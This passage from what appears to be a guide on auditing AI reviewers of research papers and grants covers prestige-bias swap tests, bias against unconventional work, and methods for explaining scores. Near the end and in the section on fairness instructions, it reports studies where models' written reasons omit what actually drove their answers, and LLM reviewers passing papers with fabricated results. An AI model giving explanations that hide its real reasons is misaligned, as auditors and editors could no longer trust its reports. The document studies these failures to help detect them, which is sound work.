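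Their statistical test also treated versions of the same paper as different papers, which loses the main advantage of a swap test. Llama 3.3, for example, put 48 papers in the top quarter with a prestigious affiliation and 41 with a less prestigious one. If those 48 included all of the 41, all seven changes favoured prestige, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time. The totals don't show whether the 48 did include all of the 41.

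An experiment on a different task shows that a test's design can determine whether it detects a preference. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked LLMs to act as professors and decide whether to share an article, a dataset or a CV with someone who had emailed them. At first the models approved every request, so the test could not reveal any preference. The researchers then made the models choose between two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose people from the Global South, while two small open-weight models did the opposite. A tester should therefore look for effects that favour less privileged applicants as well as effects that disadvantage them.

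### Audits of 2026 models

Most of the models in these audits were old by the end of 2026. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 600 ICLR 2026 submissions. The models were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model rated each paper once without an author and once with each of three author descriptions. The least prestigious description was of "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", and the most prestigious was of a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

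Changing the description of the author from least to most prestigious raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four of the five models. The increase was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5, so newer and more capable models can still show prestige bias. An ordinary name and university would probably have a smaller effect, because the test compared extremes and the prompt stated the author's reputation outright.

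These increases are larger than the effect the same study estimated for human reviewers. The study compared papers that were public as preprints before review, whose authors a reviewer could have looked up, with papers that were not. Being able to look up the authors added only about 0.06 to 0.19 points over the full range of institutional prestige. But many human reviewers probably never looked, while the models were given the description, so this doesn't show that the models are more biased than people.

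*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested three other recent models and five small open-weight ones on a related task. Each model had to recommend one of ten computer science papers in answer to a research question. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts fixed and swapped the journal or conference, the authors and their institutions, and the citation counts between high-status and low-status papers. This changed 39.2% of the recommendations overall. The rate was 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

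These figures probably overstate the preference for prestige. The models ran at their default settings, so some recommendations might have changed even with identical inputs. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations moved to a paper with higher authority. In another condition, where the researchers gave mid-ranking papers inflated credentials, that share was 68.2%. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the inflated papers slightly less often than the study's estimate of chance. The evidence for prestige bias in the newest models therefore comes mainly from Zhao and colleagues.

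In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference had the most influence on the score and the authors' institution had almost none. Cao and colleagues' citation models also responded most to the journal or conference. If an organisation scores published papers and its model's input includes the journal or conference name, the swap test should change that name as well as the author's.

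### Small effects near a cut-off

As with the gender gap in citations, a cut-off can magnify a small average difference in scores, and the same bias does more harm when fewer papers pass. In the *PNAS* test, the editor's penalty of about 0.8 points equalled 0.08 standard deviations of the scores. Suppose two groups of papers are equally good, but one gets this penalty, and the scores follow a bell curve. If 10% of the favoured group passes the cut-off, only 8.7% of the other group does, a pass rate 13% lower. If half of the favoured group passes, the other group's pass rate is only about 6% lower.

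The half-point effect for Claude Opus 5 would matter much more. ICLR 2026 accepted 39% of the papers that received a decision. If a model's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 39% of papers by famous authors passed, only about 27% of equally good papers by little-known authors would pass. When the number of places is fixed, each paper that passes because of its author's reputation displaces another.

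Macharla Vasu and colleagues directly counted how many decisions changed for four models when they added a university to the papers. They set each model's cut-off for acceptance from its ratings of the papers without an author, based on the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%.

| Model | Accepted papers that became rejected: highly ranked university | Accepted papers that became rejected: lower-ranked university | Rejected papers that became accepted: highly ranked university | Rejected papers that became accepted: lower-ranked university |
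|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

The paper highlights that QwQ 32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when they were listed as coming from a highly ranked university. But it also accepted 17.5% when the listed university was lower-ranked, so most of the changed decisions came from adding any author and university. The effect of prestige is the difference, about 4 percentage points. Across the four models, it ranges from 2.4 to 7.1 points, which is much smaller than 21.4% but still large for a cue unrelated to the paper's content.

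Such effects are concentrated among borderline papers. Zhao and colleagues analysed human reviews and found that, for papers whose authors a reviewer could have looked up, one step up a ten-step scale of institutional prestige was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of reaching an average rating of 4.5. The increase was only 0.2 points for a rating of 2 and 0.3 points for a rating of 7. Better institutions may also produce better papers, so this may not all be bias. The pattern still supports choosing borderline papers for a swap test, since a test of mostly excellent or terrible papers could find hardly any flips.

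### Telling the model to be fair

An obvious fix is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore prestige, and Jinadu and colleagues tried two versions of this instruction. In the milder one, they told the models to judge only the technical contribution and not to consider fame, institution, h-index or citation counts. In the stronger one, they told the models to ignore all signals of prestige and judge only the abstract.

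With the stronger instruction, 31.4% of recommendations changed, down from 44.2%, so most of the effect remained. The instruction barely affected how often inflated credentials changed a recommendation. The milder instruction seems to have backfired in the newer models, where the share of recommendations that changed rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant by itself, but the three together are.

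Nobody knows why this happened. The milder instruction, at least as the paper summarises it, didn't mention the journal or conference, so the models may have given less weight to the cues it listed and more to the one it left out.

An instruction can also make a bias harder to notice. With the stronger instruction, the share of the models' written justifications that mentioned authority fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, while the share of changed recommendations fell much less. Someone who read only the justifications would think the instruction had removed most of the bias.

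Howell and colleagues also consider such instructions unreliable and recommend removing the author's identity from the input instead. If a funder can't do that, it should repeat the whole swap test with the new instruction, and again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### What changing a name leaves out

A model can pass a swap test and still give some groups lower scores, because their papers may differ in more than names and institutions. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* analysed ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 REF articles, which it scored without any author information. Articles with male first authors still tended to get higher scores, although solo-authored work in the social sciences, arts and humanities showed no such difference. The complexity of the abstracts did not explain the pattern, but field, topic or method might. Whether this is bias depends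 on whether the articles were equally good, which a swap test doesn't measure.

Writing style can also put some authors at a disadvantage. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had LLMs review versions of the same papers rewritten to sound either more or less like a native English speaker's writing. GPT-5.5 preferred the native-sounding version 6.8 times as often as the other. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers who write in a second language could therefore get lower scores even if nobody tells the model who they are. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, report that AI review systems also penalise cautious writing, which could hurt authors who describe the limits of their work honestly.

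Statements about the use of AI may be another such cue. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), earlier research found that LLM judges scored a text higher when told that Claude had written it and lower when told that Gemini had, whichever model was the real author. A tester can use the same procedure to check for these effects, changing the style or the statement instead of the name. If the style is changed, someone who knows the field has to confirm that the rewritten version makes the same scientific claims.

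## Testing whether unconventional work is marked down

A swap test also cannot show whether a model undervalues a paper because the research itself is unusual. Unconventional work uses methods, topics or combinations of sources that differ markedly from what its field usually publishes or funds. Some of it is bad, so a lower average score does not prove bias. The concern is that a good unconventional paper may get a lower score than an equally good conventional one.

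### Why training on past success can cause this

Training data contains few examples of any particular kind of unusual work, so a model's predictions about it are less accurate. Lower accuracy alone can keep unconventional papers off a shortlist. Suppose conventional and unconventional papers are equally good, and quality in both groups follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's predictions correlate with quality at 0.6 for conventional papers and 0.3 for unconventional ones. A model that minimises its squared errors predicts closer to the average when it has less information about quality, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 for conventional papers and 0.3 for unconventional ones. If a funder shortlists every paper that scores above 0.6, about 16% of the conventional papers pass, but only about 2% of the unconventional ones.

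The same model would favour unconventional work if the funder used it only to reject papers that score below −0.6, because it would reject about 16% of conventional papers and 2% of unconventional ones. Real models may make less cautious predictions, though. They can apply patterns from conventional papers where these don't hold, for example by marking down a paper for lacking a standard benchmark when its topic has none. The "la Caixa" foundation uses its algorithms only to flag weak proposals, but they would still have made it miss an atypical proposal that deserved a closer look.

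Measuring the target too early makes this worse. Suppose one paper gets 10 citations a year from the start, while another gets one a year for four years and then 20 a year. After three years they have 30 and 3 citations, but after ten years they have 100 and 124. A model trained on three-year counts learns to give low scores to papers like the second one.

LLM reviewers can have a related problem even if nobody trained them on citations. Most of the research in their training data is fluent and follows a standard structure, so they may treat those features as signs of quality. This explanation fits the finding that ChatGPT's scores for REF articles tracked the complexity of an abstract's language more closely than the assessors' scores did.

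### How researchers measure novelty

One common measure of unconventionality uses a paper's references. The researcher lists every pair of journals that the paper cites (190 pairs if it cites 20 journals) and checks whether any earlier paper cited the same pair. A new pair counts for more if papers rarely cite the two journals alongside the same other journals.

This measure misses a new idea that builds on familiar literature, such as a surprising proof that cites only the usual mathematics journals. It can also make a routine paper look novel because the author added a few odd references. Proposals often have short reference lists, which makes the measure less reliable for funders.

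Another approach, like MIRAI, turns each text into a list of numbers, then measures how far a paper is from earlier ones. It works without references, but it can rate an old idea in new vocabulary as original and an important result in standard language as ordinary. Style may affect it too. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban cite earlier work suggesting that originality ratings may reflect the style of an LLM's answers more than their ideas. To separate the two, they score the same answers in their original wording and in a less wordy version.

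A newer kind of tool searches for earlier papers that did the same thing as the one under review. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to extract a paper's claimed contributions and write 6 to 12 search queries. In the worked example, it filtered 2,328 search results down to 73 papers. It ranks candidates by relevance and ignores citation counts and journal prestige. It then compares the claims with the full text of the earlier papers and quotes the passages it relies on, so a reviewer can check them.

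Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and say that it can find closely related papers that the submissions' authors may have overlooked. Their analysis is preliminary and doesn't establish how often the system misses such papers. The tool can show that an idea appears to be new, but not whether it is worth pursuing, which a funder also needs to know.

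### Late citations

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that early citations undervalue novel work. It applied the journal-pair measure to research articles from 2001 across all fields. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in the long run, but less likely to be top-cited in the short run. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected. A model that uses early citations as its target and the journal as an input would therefore mark these papers down for both reasons.

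Novel papers also had more variable citation counts. Many citation models miss this because they predict average log citations. Suppose two groups of papers have the same average log citations, but the standard deviation is 1.0 in one group and 1.3 in the other. If 1% of papers in the less variable group reach a given citation count, 3.7% of papers in the more variable group will reach it. A model that predicts the average scores both groups the same, although a funder looking for major successes should prefer the more variable one. Training the model to predict the probability of a major success, over a long enough period, would fix this.

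Some papers' citations take off too late for any practical target to include them. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for such cases. One example is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, whose citations took off only in the 1990s. Ke and colleagues found delays of every length, with no sharp line between these papers and the rest. It isn't feasible to wait 60 years for training data, so a funder that wants to support this kind of work has to rely partly on judgement.

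### Human reviewers and novelty

Human reviewers may mark down novel work too, and a model trained on their scores would learn to do the same. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a medical research competition, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and so did proposals close to the evaluator's own expertise.

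Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, stricter evaluators don't explain the lower scores for novel proposals, but those proposals may still have been worse, since nobody can assign novelty at random. The result is still a good reason to test the human panel in the same way as the model before attributing any bias to the model.

Liu and colleagues also cite Machado's (2026) study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, which found the opposite for human reviewers. Humans were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. This may be compatible with the result from Boudreau and colleagues, who measured novelty from new combinations of subject keywords. Machado used human ratings, and people who like a proposal may be more willing to call it novel. If so, this would also make GPT-4o look worse than it is, since its selections didn't reflect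 the reviewers' general liking for those proposals.

Panels can also disadvantage unusual work without disliking novelty. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two projects on AI news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and has an established dataset and an agreed measure of success. The other studies systems in a language with few speakers and has neither yet. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if every panel does so, the other language never gets a dataset. A better scoring model wouldn't solve this problem, because the second proposal really is less ready. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, judged by how much uncertainty the work would resolve.

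### What LLM reviewers comment on

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, compared what LLMs and human experts comment on when they review papers. They extracted 3,657 strengths and weaknesses from expert reviews of 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024, focusing on those behind the final decision. Eight LLMs then reviewed the same papers. Another LLM labelled each point by what it was about, such as the method or the experiments, and by the criterion it applied, such as validity, novelty or clarity. Its criterion labels agreed well with the researchers' own.

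The LLMs concentrated more on technical validity than the experts did, and they rarely criticised a lack of novelty. Shin and colleagues measured how closely the models matched the experts with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses the experts' points or raises different ones. For the three models whose scores they break down, the score was 0.95 for weaknesses in validity, but for weaknesses in novelty it was 0.12 for two models and 0.01 for the third. The models matched the experts much more closely when praising novelty, with a score of 0.66.

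This doesn't directly show that LLMs mark down unconventional work. A reviewer who overlooks a lack of novelty rates derivative papers too highly, but in a competition with a fixed number of places, papers that are more original then lose part of their advantage. The models were also too lenient in general, since none recommended rejection for more than 28% of these rejected papers.

Fine-tuning seems to improve a model's reviews less than their overall mix of topics suggests. After Shin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on expert reviews, the mix of topics in its reviews became much closer to the experts', but its agreement with them about individual papers fell from 0.348 to 0.306. The model had learned how often to raise each topic but had not become better at raising it for the same papers as the experts.

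Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a similar difference with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They gave the model a reference paper for each possible rating, choosing papers whose human reviewers had all agreed on that rating. The model still overrated papers that people had rated low, although some of that would happen with any second reviewer. Human reviewers put more emphasis than the model on the novelty of the study design and on clear presentation, and less on empirical rigour and technical implementation.

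The papers and their reviews had been public for years when Zhu and colleagues ran this test. They asked the model whether it had seen each paper before and discarded its review if the answer was yes, but a model often can't report what was in its training data. If the model had learned from the original reviews, it may differ from human reviewers more than the study found.

### Whether LLM reviewers prefer LLM-written papers

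If LLM reviewers reward familiar text, they might especially favour text written by other LLMs. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation with 100 human-written ICLR papers and LLM-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 played both the reviewers and the senior reviewer who sums up their views. The average scores were close, at 6.21 out of 10 for the LLM-written papers and 5.94 for the human ones, but with a cut-off of 6, 78% of the LLM-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human ones.

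The LLM-written papers did not deserve this lead, because Li and colleagues saved time by having the LLM predict experimental results instead of running the experiments. Human judges looked at the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to be good evidence that people prefer the human papers, but the judgements give no sign that people share the model's preference.

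The team then had an LLM polish the human papers while keeping their content. Papers that had averaged 5.69 averaged 5.94 after the LLM polished 40% of their text. This is stronger evidence of a preference for style than the comparison between different papers was, because the research stayed the same.

In the simulation, human papers also scored lower when their abstracts used more negative words, such as those about bias, risks or limitations. About 5% of the human papers still failed after five rounds of revision, and ICLR had actually accepted one of these. Critical papers may have differed in other ways, so it is uncertain whether the wording caused the lower scores. But a model that penalizes negative wording could plausibly mark down unconventional work, since challenging a field often requires describing what is wrong with it.

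Data from real conferences shows a different pattern. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word frequencies to estimate which texts an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviewers scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. At first sight, LLM-assisted reviewers seem to have been especially lenient towards LLM-assisted papers.

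When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, that extra leniency shrank from 0.38 to about 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. They found no clear difference among accepted papers either. They explain the original difference by saying that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that LLM-assisted papers are more often weak. They estimate that LLMs had helped with 6.2% of the papers that another human reviewer rated 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

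They also had GPT-4o write reviews without human help, and it rated nearly every paper 6 or 7. A model that scores papers so uniformly will always seem to favour whichever group people rate lower. Human reviewers gave LLM-assisted papers 4.15 on average and other papers 5.12. If the model gave every paper 6.5, it would score the first group 2.35 points above the human average and the second only 1.38 points above, even though it treated both groups identically.

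This explanation probably accounts for most of the pattern at conferences, but it doesn't refute the simulation's result. A model that gave every paper the same rating would not have rated the LLM-written papers higher, and differences in quality can't explain why polishing the same paper raised its score. The two studies also examined different things, since most of the LLM-assisted conference papers were probably human research with some LLM-written text. Organisations should therefore test whether polishing a paper raises the score their own LLM reviewer gives it, rather than assume that every LLM reviewer favours LLM-written work.

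### Recall by group

The most direct test for bias against unconventional work starts with papers that later succeeded. Recall is the share of these that the model passes, and the rest are false rejections. Suppose a funder collects 200 such papers, 40 of them unconventional, and gets these results:

| Group | Successful papers | Passed | False rejections | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 160 | 144 | 16 | 90% |
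| Unconventional | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 168 | 32 | 84% |

A good unconventional paper is four times as likely to be rejected as a good conventional one, although the overall recall of 84% looks acceptable. The funder can only see this difference if it reports recall for each group.

With 40 unconventional papers, the 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A sample this small could easily miss a 10-point gap. Detecting one reliably would take about 200 successful papers in each group, so a funder should collect extra unconventional papers instead of drawing a random sample.

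Someone has to decide which papers are unconventional before the model scores them. Journal pairs and text distance miss different kinds of unconventional work, so the test should use both, and experts in the field should check a sample. Papers should be compared within each field and year, or the "unconventional" group may just contain papers from small fields. If the scoring model is also used to measure text distance, its weaknesses will affect both the labels and the scores.

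As with DELPHI, recall is not enough by itself, so the funder should also check what share of unsuccessful papers pass in each group. If the model passes 50% of the unsuccessful conventional papers but only 20% of the unsuccessful unconventional ones, it is stricter with unconventional work in general. If it passes 50% of both, it is worse at telling good unconventional work from bad, and making it more lenient would let in many more weak papers.

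As in a swap test, the papers should be newer than the model's training data, here because an LLM may otherwise have been trained on text that shows which ones became famous. Sharma and colleagues generated reviews with GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 because GPT-5's training data probably included the original reviews.

LLM reviewers are hard to test for bias against unconventional work because novel work can take a decade to succeed, while papers newer than a current model's training data are often less than two years old. A funder that trains its own model from scratch can avoid this problem by, for example, training it only on data available in 2010 and testing it on papers from 2011, whose later history is known. That doesn't work if the system includes a modern language model trained on text about the intervening years.

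The practical alternative for an LLM reviewer is to define success by experts' blind marks instead of later citations. The funder would have several experts from different parts of the field mark each of a set of new, unpublished proposals, then check how many of the highly marked ones the LLM passes in each group. The experts may themselves be biased against novelty, so the test may miss any bias they share with the model. To get some idea of the size of that shared bias, the funder could run the older test on its past panels, using proposals whose results are now known.

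### How authors may adapt to the scorer

A test on old papers can become outdated once authors know how a model scores. They can polish their text or choose safer projects, which may raise scores without improving the research. In BadScientist, an adversarial test described by Liu and colleagues, LLM review systems accepted up to 82% of papers with fabricated results. Some reviews raised integrity concerns but still gave a passing score.

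Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports an analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals with stronger signs of AI use tended to be more conventional, meaning more similar to recently funded work. According to Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants*, the researchers found that the similarity reflected changes in what people proposed, not just in how they wrote.

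Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that at NIH, these proposals were also more likely to win funding, and the funded projects led to more papers but not more highly cited ones. At NSF, it reports no significant link with funding or the number of papers. The AI may have suggested ideas close to its training data, so these findings don't show that applicants were adapting to a machine scorer. Either way, a model trained on these awards would have even fewer examples of unusual work to learn from.

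Liu and colleagues use game theory to show how adaptation could become self-reinforcing. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to be accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and low-effort proxies for merit, such as polished presentation or an automated score. Over time, both groups move towards whichever choice benefits them more.

In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. An exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce and an acceptance-oriented one costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and reviewers who use proxies do the reverse. If all reviewers are careful, exploratory research therefore pays 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and acceptance-oriented research pays 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. If a share y of reviews relies on proxies, the advantage of acceptance-oriented research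 is

−0.1 + 0.4y

which is positive once y exceeds 25%. Authors start to switch while most reviews are still careful. For reviewers, the advantage of using proxies is −0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the share of acceptance-oriented authors, because cheaper papers mean more reviewing. Proxies become the better choice once x exceeds 50%.

If both shares are above these thresholds, researchers and reviewers reinforce each other's behaviour until all research is acceptance-oriented and all reviews rely on proxies. If both are below, the community moves towards exploratory research and careful review. If only one is above, the result depends on the starting point and on how fast each side adapts. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the value of an exploratory one, accepted work is worth 40% less in the first final state than in the second. Publication counts would not show this loss, because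 reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states.

Leaving the bad state is expensive in this example. If a funder relies on audits alone, it must guarantee careful assessment for more than 75% of submissions, which would remove most of the savings from automation. It could instead pay reviewers enough to make careful work worthwhile, and stop once enough authors and reviewers had switched.

The result shows only that such a trap is possible. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from any conference or funder. They also assume that reviewers who use proxies prefer acceptance-oriented papers, which a funder would need to check in its own system. The loss of value is an assumption too. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2 times as much as an exploratory one, authors and reviewers would behave the same way, but science would gain.

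A funder can check its own data for signs that applicants are adapting to the model. Each year, experts could blindly mark a small random sample of proposals, including some that the model rejected, on a scale tied to the same reference proposals every year. If the model's scores rise from year to year while the experts' marks stay flat, applicants are probably learning to write for the model. The funder could also track how much new proposals differ from earlier ones, using a measure that applicants have no incentive to influence.

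## Finding out why a paper got its score

Tests on groups of papers can show that a model undervalues some of them, but an editor with one surprising score still has to find out what produced it. An editor who asks why a paper got its score may be asking what drives the model's scores in general, what drove this score, or what change to the paper would have altered it.

An auditor checking the system for a funder mostly needs to know what affects its scores in general, for example whether it relies on the applicant's university. An editor needs to know what led to one score, to decide whether to trust it. An author needs to know what change would have altered that score, and in some places may have a legal right to an explanation. The answers can be quite different. A model might rely mostly on references across all papers, yet give one paper a low score because its abstract is vague, and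 the author might be able to raise that score most easily by adding a few references.

### Models simple enough to read

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce the score. The usual example is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a funder predicts whether a proposal will reach the interview stage from three facts: whether it justifies its sample size, whether it has pilot data (each 1 for yes and 0 for no), and how many papers the applicant has in leading journals. The model is

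total = −2.0 + 1.0 × sample size + 0.8 × pilot data + 0.3 × papers

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A proposal with a justified sample size, no pilot data and one such paper has a total of −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 33%, so it fails if the cut-off is 50%.

This formula is enough to answer all three questions. In general, each paper in a leading journal adds 0.3, whatever the proposal contains, so an auditor can see that the model rewards a track record. This proposal got 1.0 from its sample size, 0.3 from the applicant's record and nothing for pilot data. Pilot data would have raised its probability to 52%, and three more papers in leading journals would have raised it to 55%. The applicant can collect pilot data, but has good reason to complain that more papers would have raised the proposal's probability.

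But the weights describe only how the score is calculated. Pilot data may predict success because it is evidence that the idea works, or because only rich laboratories can afford a pilot study, and its weight would be 0.8 in either case. Readers also can't interpret a simple formula unless they understand its inputs. MIRAI, the citation model that reads abstracts, turns each one into 4,096 numbers, and a logistic regression on those would have 4,096 weights that nobody could interpret.

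### Removing parts of the text

The three models that the "la Caixa" foundation uses to flag weak proposals are small language models trained on biomedical text, so nobody can read them like a formula. The foundation therefore built an after-the-fact explanation, an account of a score produced by a separate method. As Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe it, the tool scores each proposal many times:

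1. It scores the full text.
2. It scores each section alone, such as the abstract or the methodology.
3. It scores the full text again with one section left out at a time.

The score here is the probability that the proposal does not belong in the bottom class. In 2023, that class covered marks below 5.54 on the reviewers' scale of 1 to 8. One chart compares each section's score with the average for that section across all proposals in the call. Another compares the full proposal's score with what it would have been without each section.

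In the published examples, a proposal's strong sections were its abstract, methodology and account of the state of the art, and its weak ones included the work plan and the section on ethical and social aspects. When the tool left sections out, the results showed that the state of the art raised the score most and the ethical and social section lowered it.

The chart shows the applicant that the ethics section lowered the score, but not why. Perhaps the section was badly written. Perhaps it described work with patients at a small local hospital, and past reviewers preferred laboratory studies. It may also have used phrases that were common in earlier proposals with low marks, for reasons unrelated to ethics. Each explanation calls for a different response, though the third may not require any change to the proposal, because the fault is in the model. The most obvious change based on the chart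 is to delete the section, which would raise the score but make the proposal worse.

A score may not have the kind of reason an applicant wants. When the people who check flagged proposals asked what criteria the model used, the foundation told them that the model had none and relied only on statistical similarities to earlier proposals and their marks. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation. They want to add methods that trace a prediction to smaller pieces of text, which would locate the source more precisely but could still leave the reason unclear.

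The method also has a technical weakness. The models learned from complete proposals, so removing a section may change the score partly because the training data contained no incomplete proposals. An LLM reviewer's scores also vary from run to run, so a tester would have to score each version several times. Soft ratings would show small changes more clearly than hard ones.

### Shapley values

Leaving out one part at a time can also miss the effect of information that appears twice. Suppose a model gives a proposal 0.7 if it mentions pilot data anywhere and 0.3 if it doesn't, and one proposal mentions them in both its abstract and its methods section. Removing either section leaves the score at 0.7, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers it to 0.3.

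Shapley values deal with this by trying every combination. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) made them popular for explaining machine-learning models. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum is over every set S of inputs that excludes i. v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S, and the last bracket is the change in the score from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the score from adding i.

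In the example, the abstract raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.2. The methods section also gets 0.2. The two credits add up to 0.4, the difference between the score with both sections and the score with neither. Shapley values always add up to the full difference in this way, which is a large part of their appeal.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is expensive because it requires scoring every combination of inputs. A paper with ten sections has 1,024 combinations. If each LLM review cost a dollar, slightly more than a review cost at AAAI-26, explaining one score would cost about $1,000. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

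Most models can't run with an input missing, so the developer has to substitute another value, such as the average or the value expected given the other inputs. This choice can affect whether the explanation shows prestige bias.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose a model can score papers from two inputs, the journal's rank and the author's record, each scaled to average 0. One paper has a value of 2 for both. The table compares a model that uses only the journal's rank with one that gives both inputs equal weight. Any missing input is set to its average, 0.

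| | Journal-only model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on journal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight on author record | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score when both inputs are 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit to journal rank | 2 | 1 |
| Credit to author record | 0 | 1 |
| Score if author record falls to 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the two inputs match for every paper in the training data, the models always give the same scores, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. Which one the developer gets may depend on a technical setting that has nothing to do with fairness. For example, many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for the journal-only model and 0.5 for the mixed one, so these methods would produce the mixed model.

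One model's explanation shows reliance on the author's record, and the other's shows none. Both explanations describe their models correctly, and the difference matters for an unknown author who gets into a top journal, because the journal-only model gives that paper twice the score the other model does. But if the journal favours famous authors, their advantage still affects the score through the journal's rank, and an auditor who checked only the credit given to the author's record would miss it.

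The result changes if the developer fills in a missing input with the value expected from the other one. Since the two always match, either is then enough to predict a score of 2. Whichever input comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 1, even in the journal-only model, which ignores the author's record. A developer could therefore report a credit of 0 or 1 for the author's record in that model, and both would be correct Shapley values. An auditor should ask how the developer filled in missing inputs.

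Something similar happened with real papers. In *Can machine learning algorithms predict publication outcomes?*, Koneru, Wei and colleagues trained two kinds of model on about 4,000 COVID-19 preprints to predict which would pass peer review and be published within a year. The models were about equally accurate, scoring 0.65 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect. To find out which inputs the models relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time, so that a paper might get another paper's university rank, and measured how much accuracy fell.

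Shuffling the lead author's university rank consistently made one model, a neural network, less accurate. The other model, a random forest, combines the answers of many decision trees and did not seem to rely heavily on any single input. Koneru and colleagues also retrained both models without the two authorship inputs, university rank and the number of authors, and accuracy hardly changed. The neural network was therefore using university rank, but a funder could have removed that input with almost no loss of accuracy. An auditor who ran only the retraining test might have wrongly concluded that university rank did not affect the scores.

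### Reasons written by an LLM

An LLM reviewer can write out its reasons, either alongside its answer or in a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Such reasons could replace these methods if they are the real causes of the answer. To test this, researchers change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasons mention what was changed.

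In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often and justified the choice in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This often changed the final answer on some tasks but rarely did on others, which suggests that in those cases the answer depended little on the written reasoning. The models in both experiments are long out of date.

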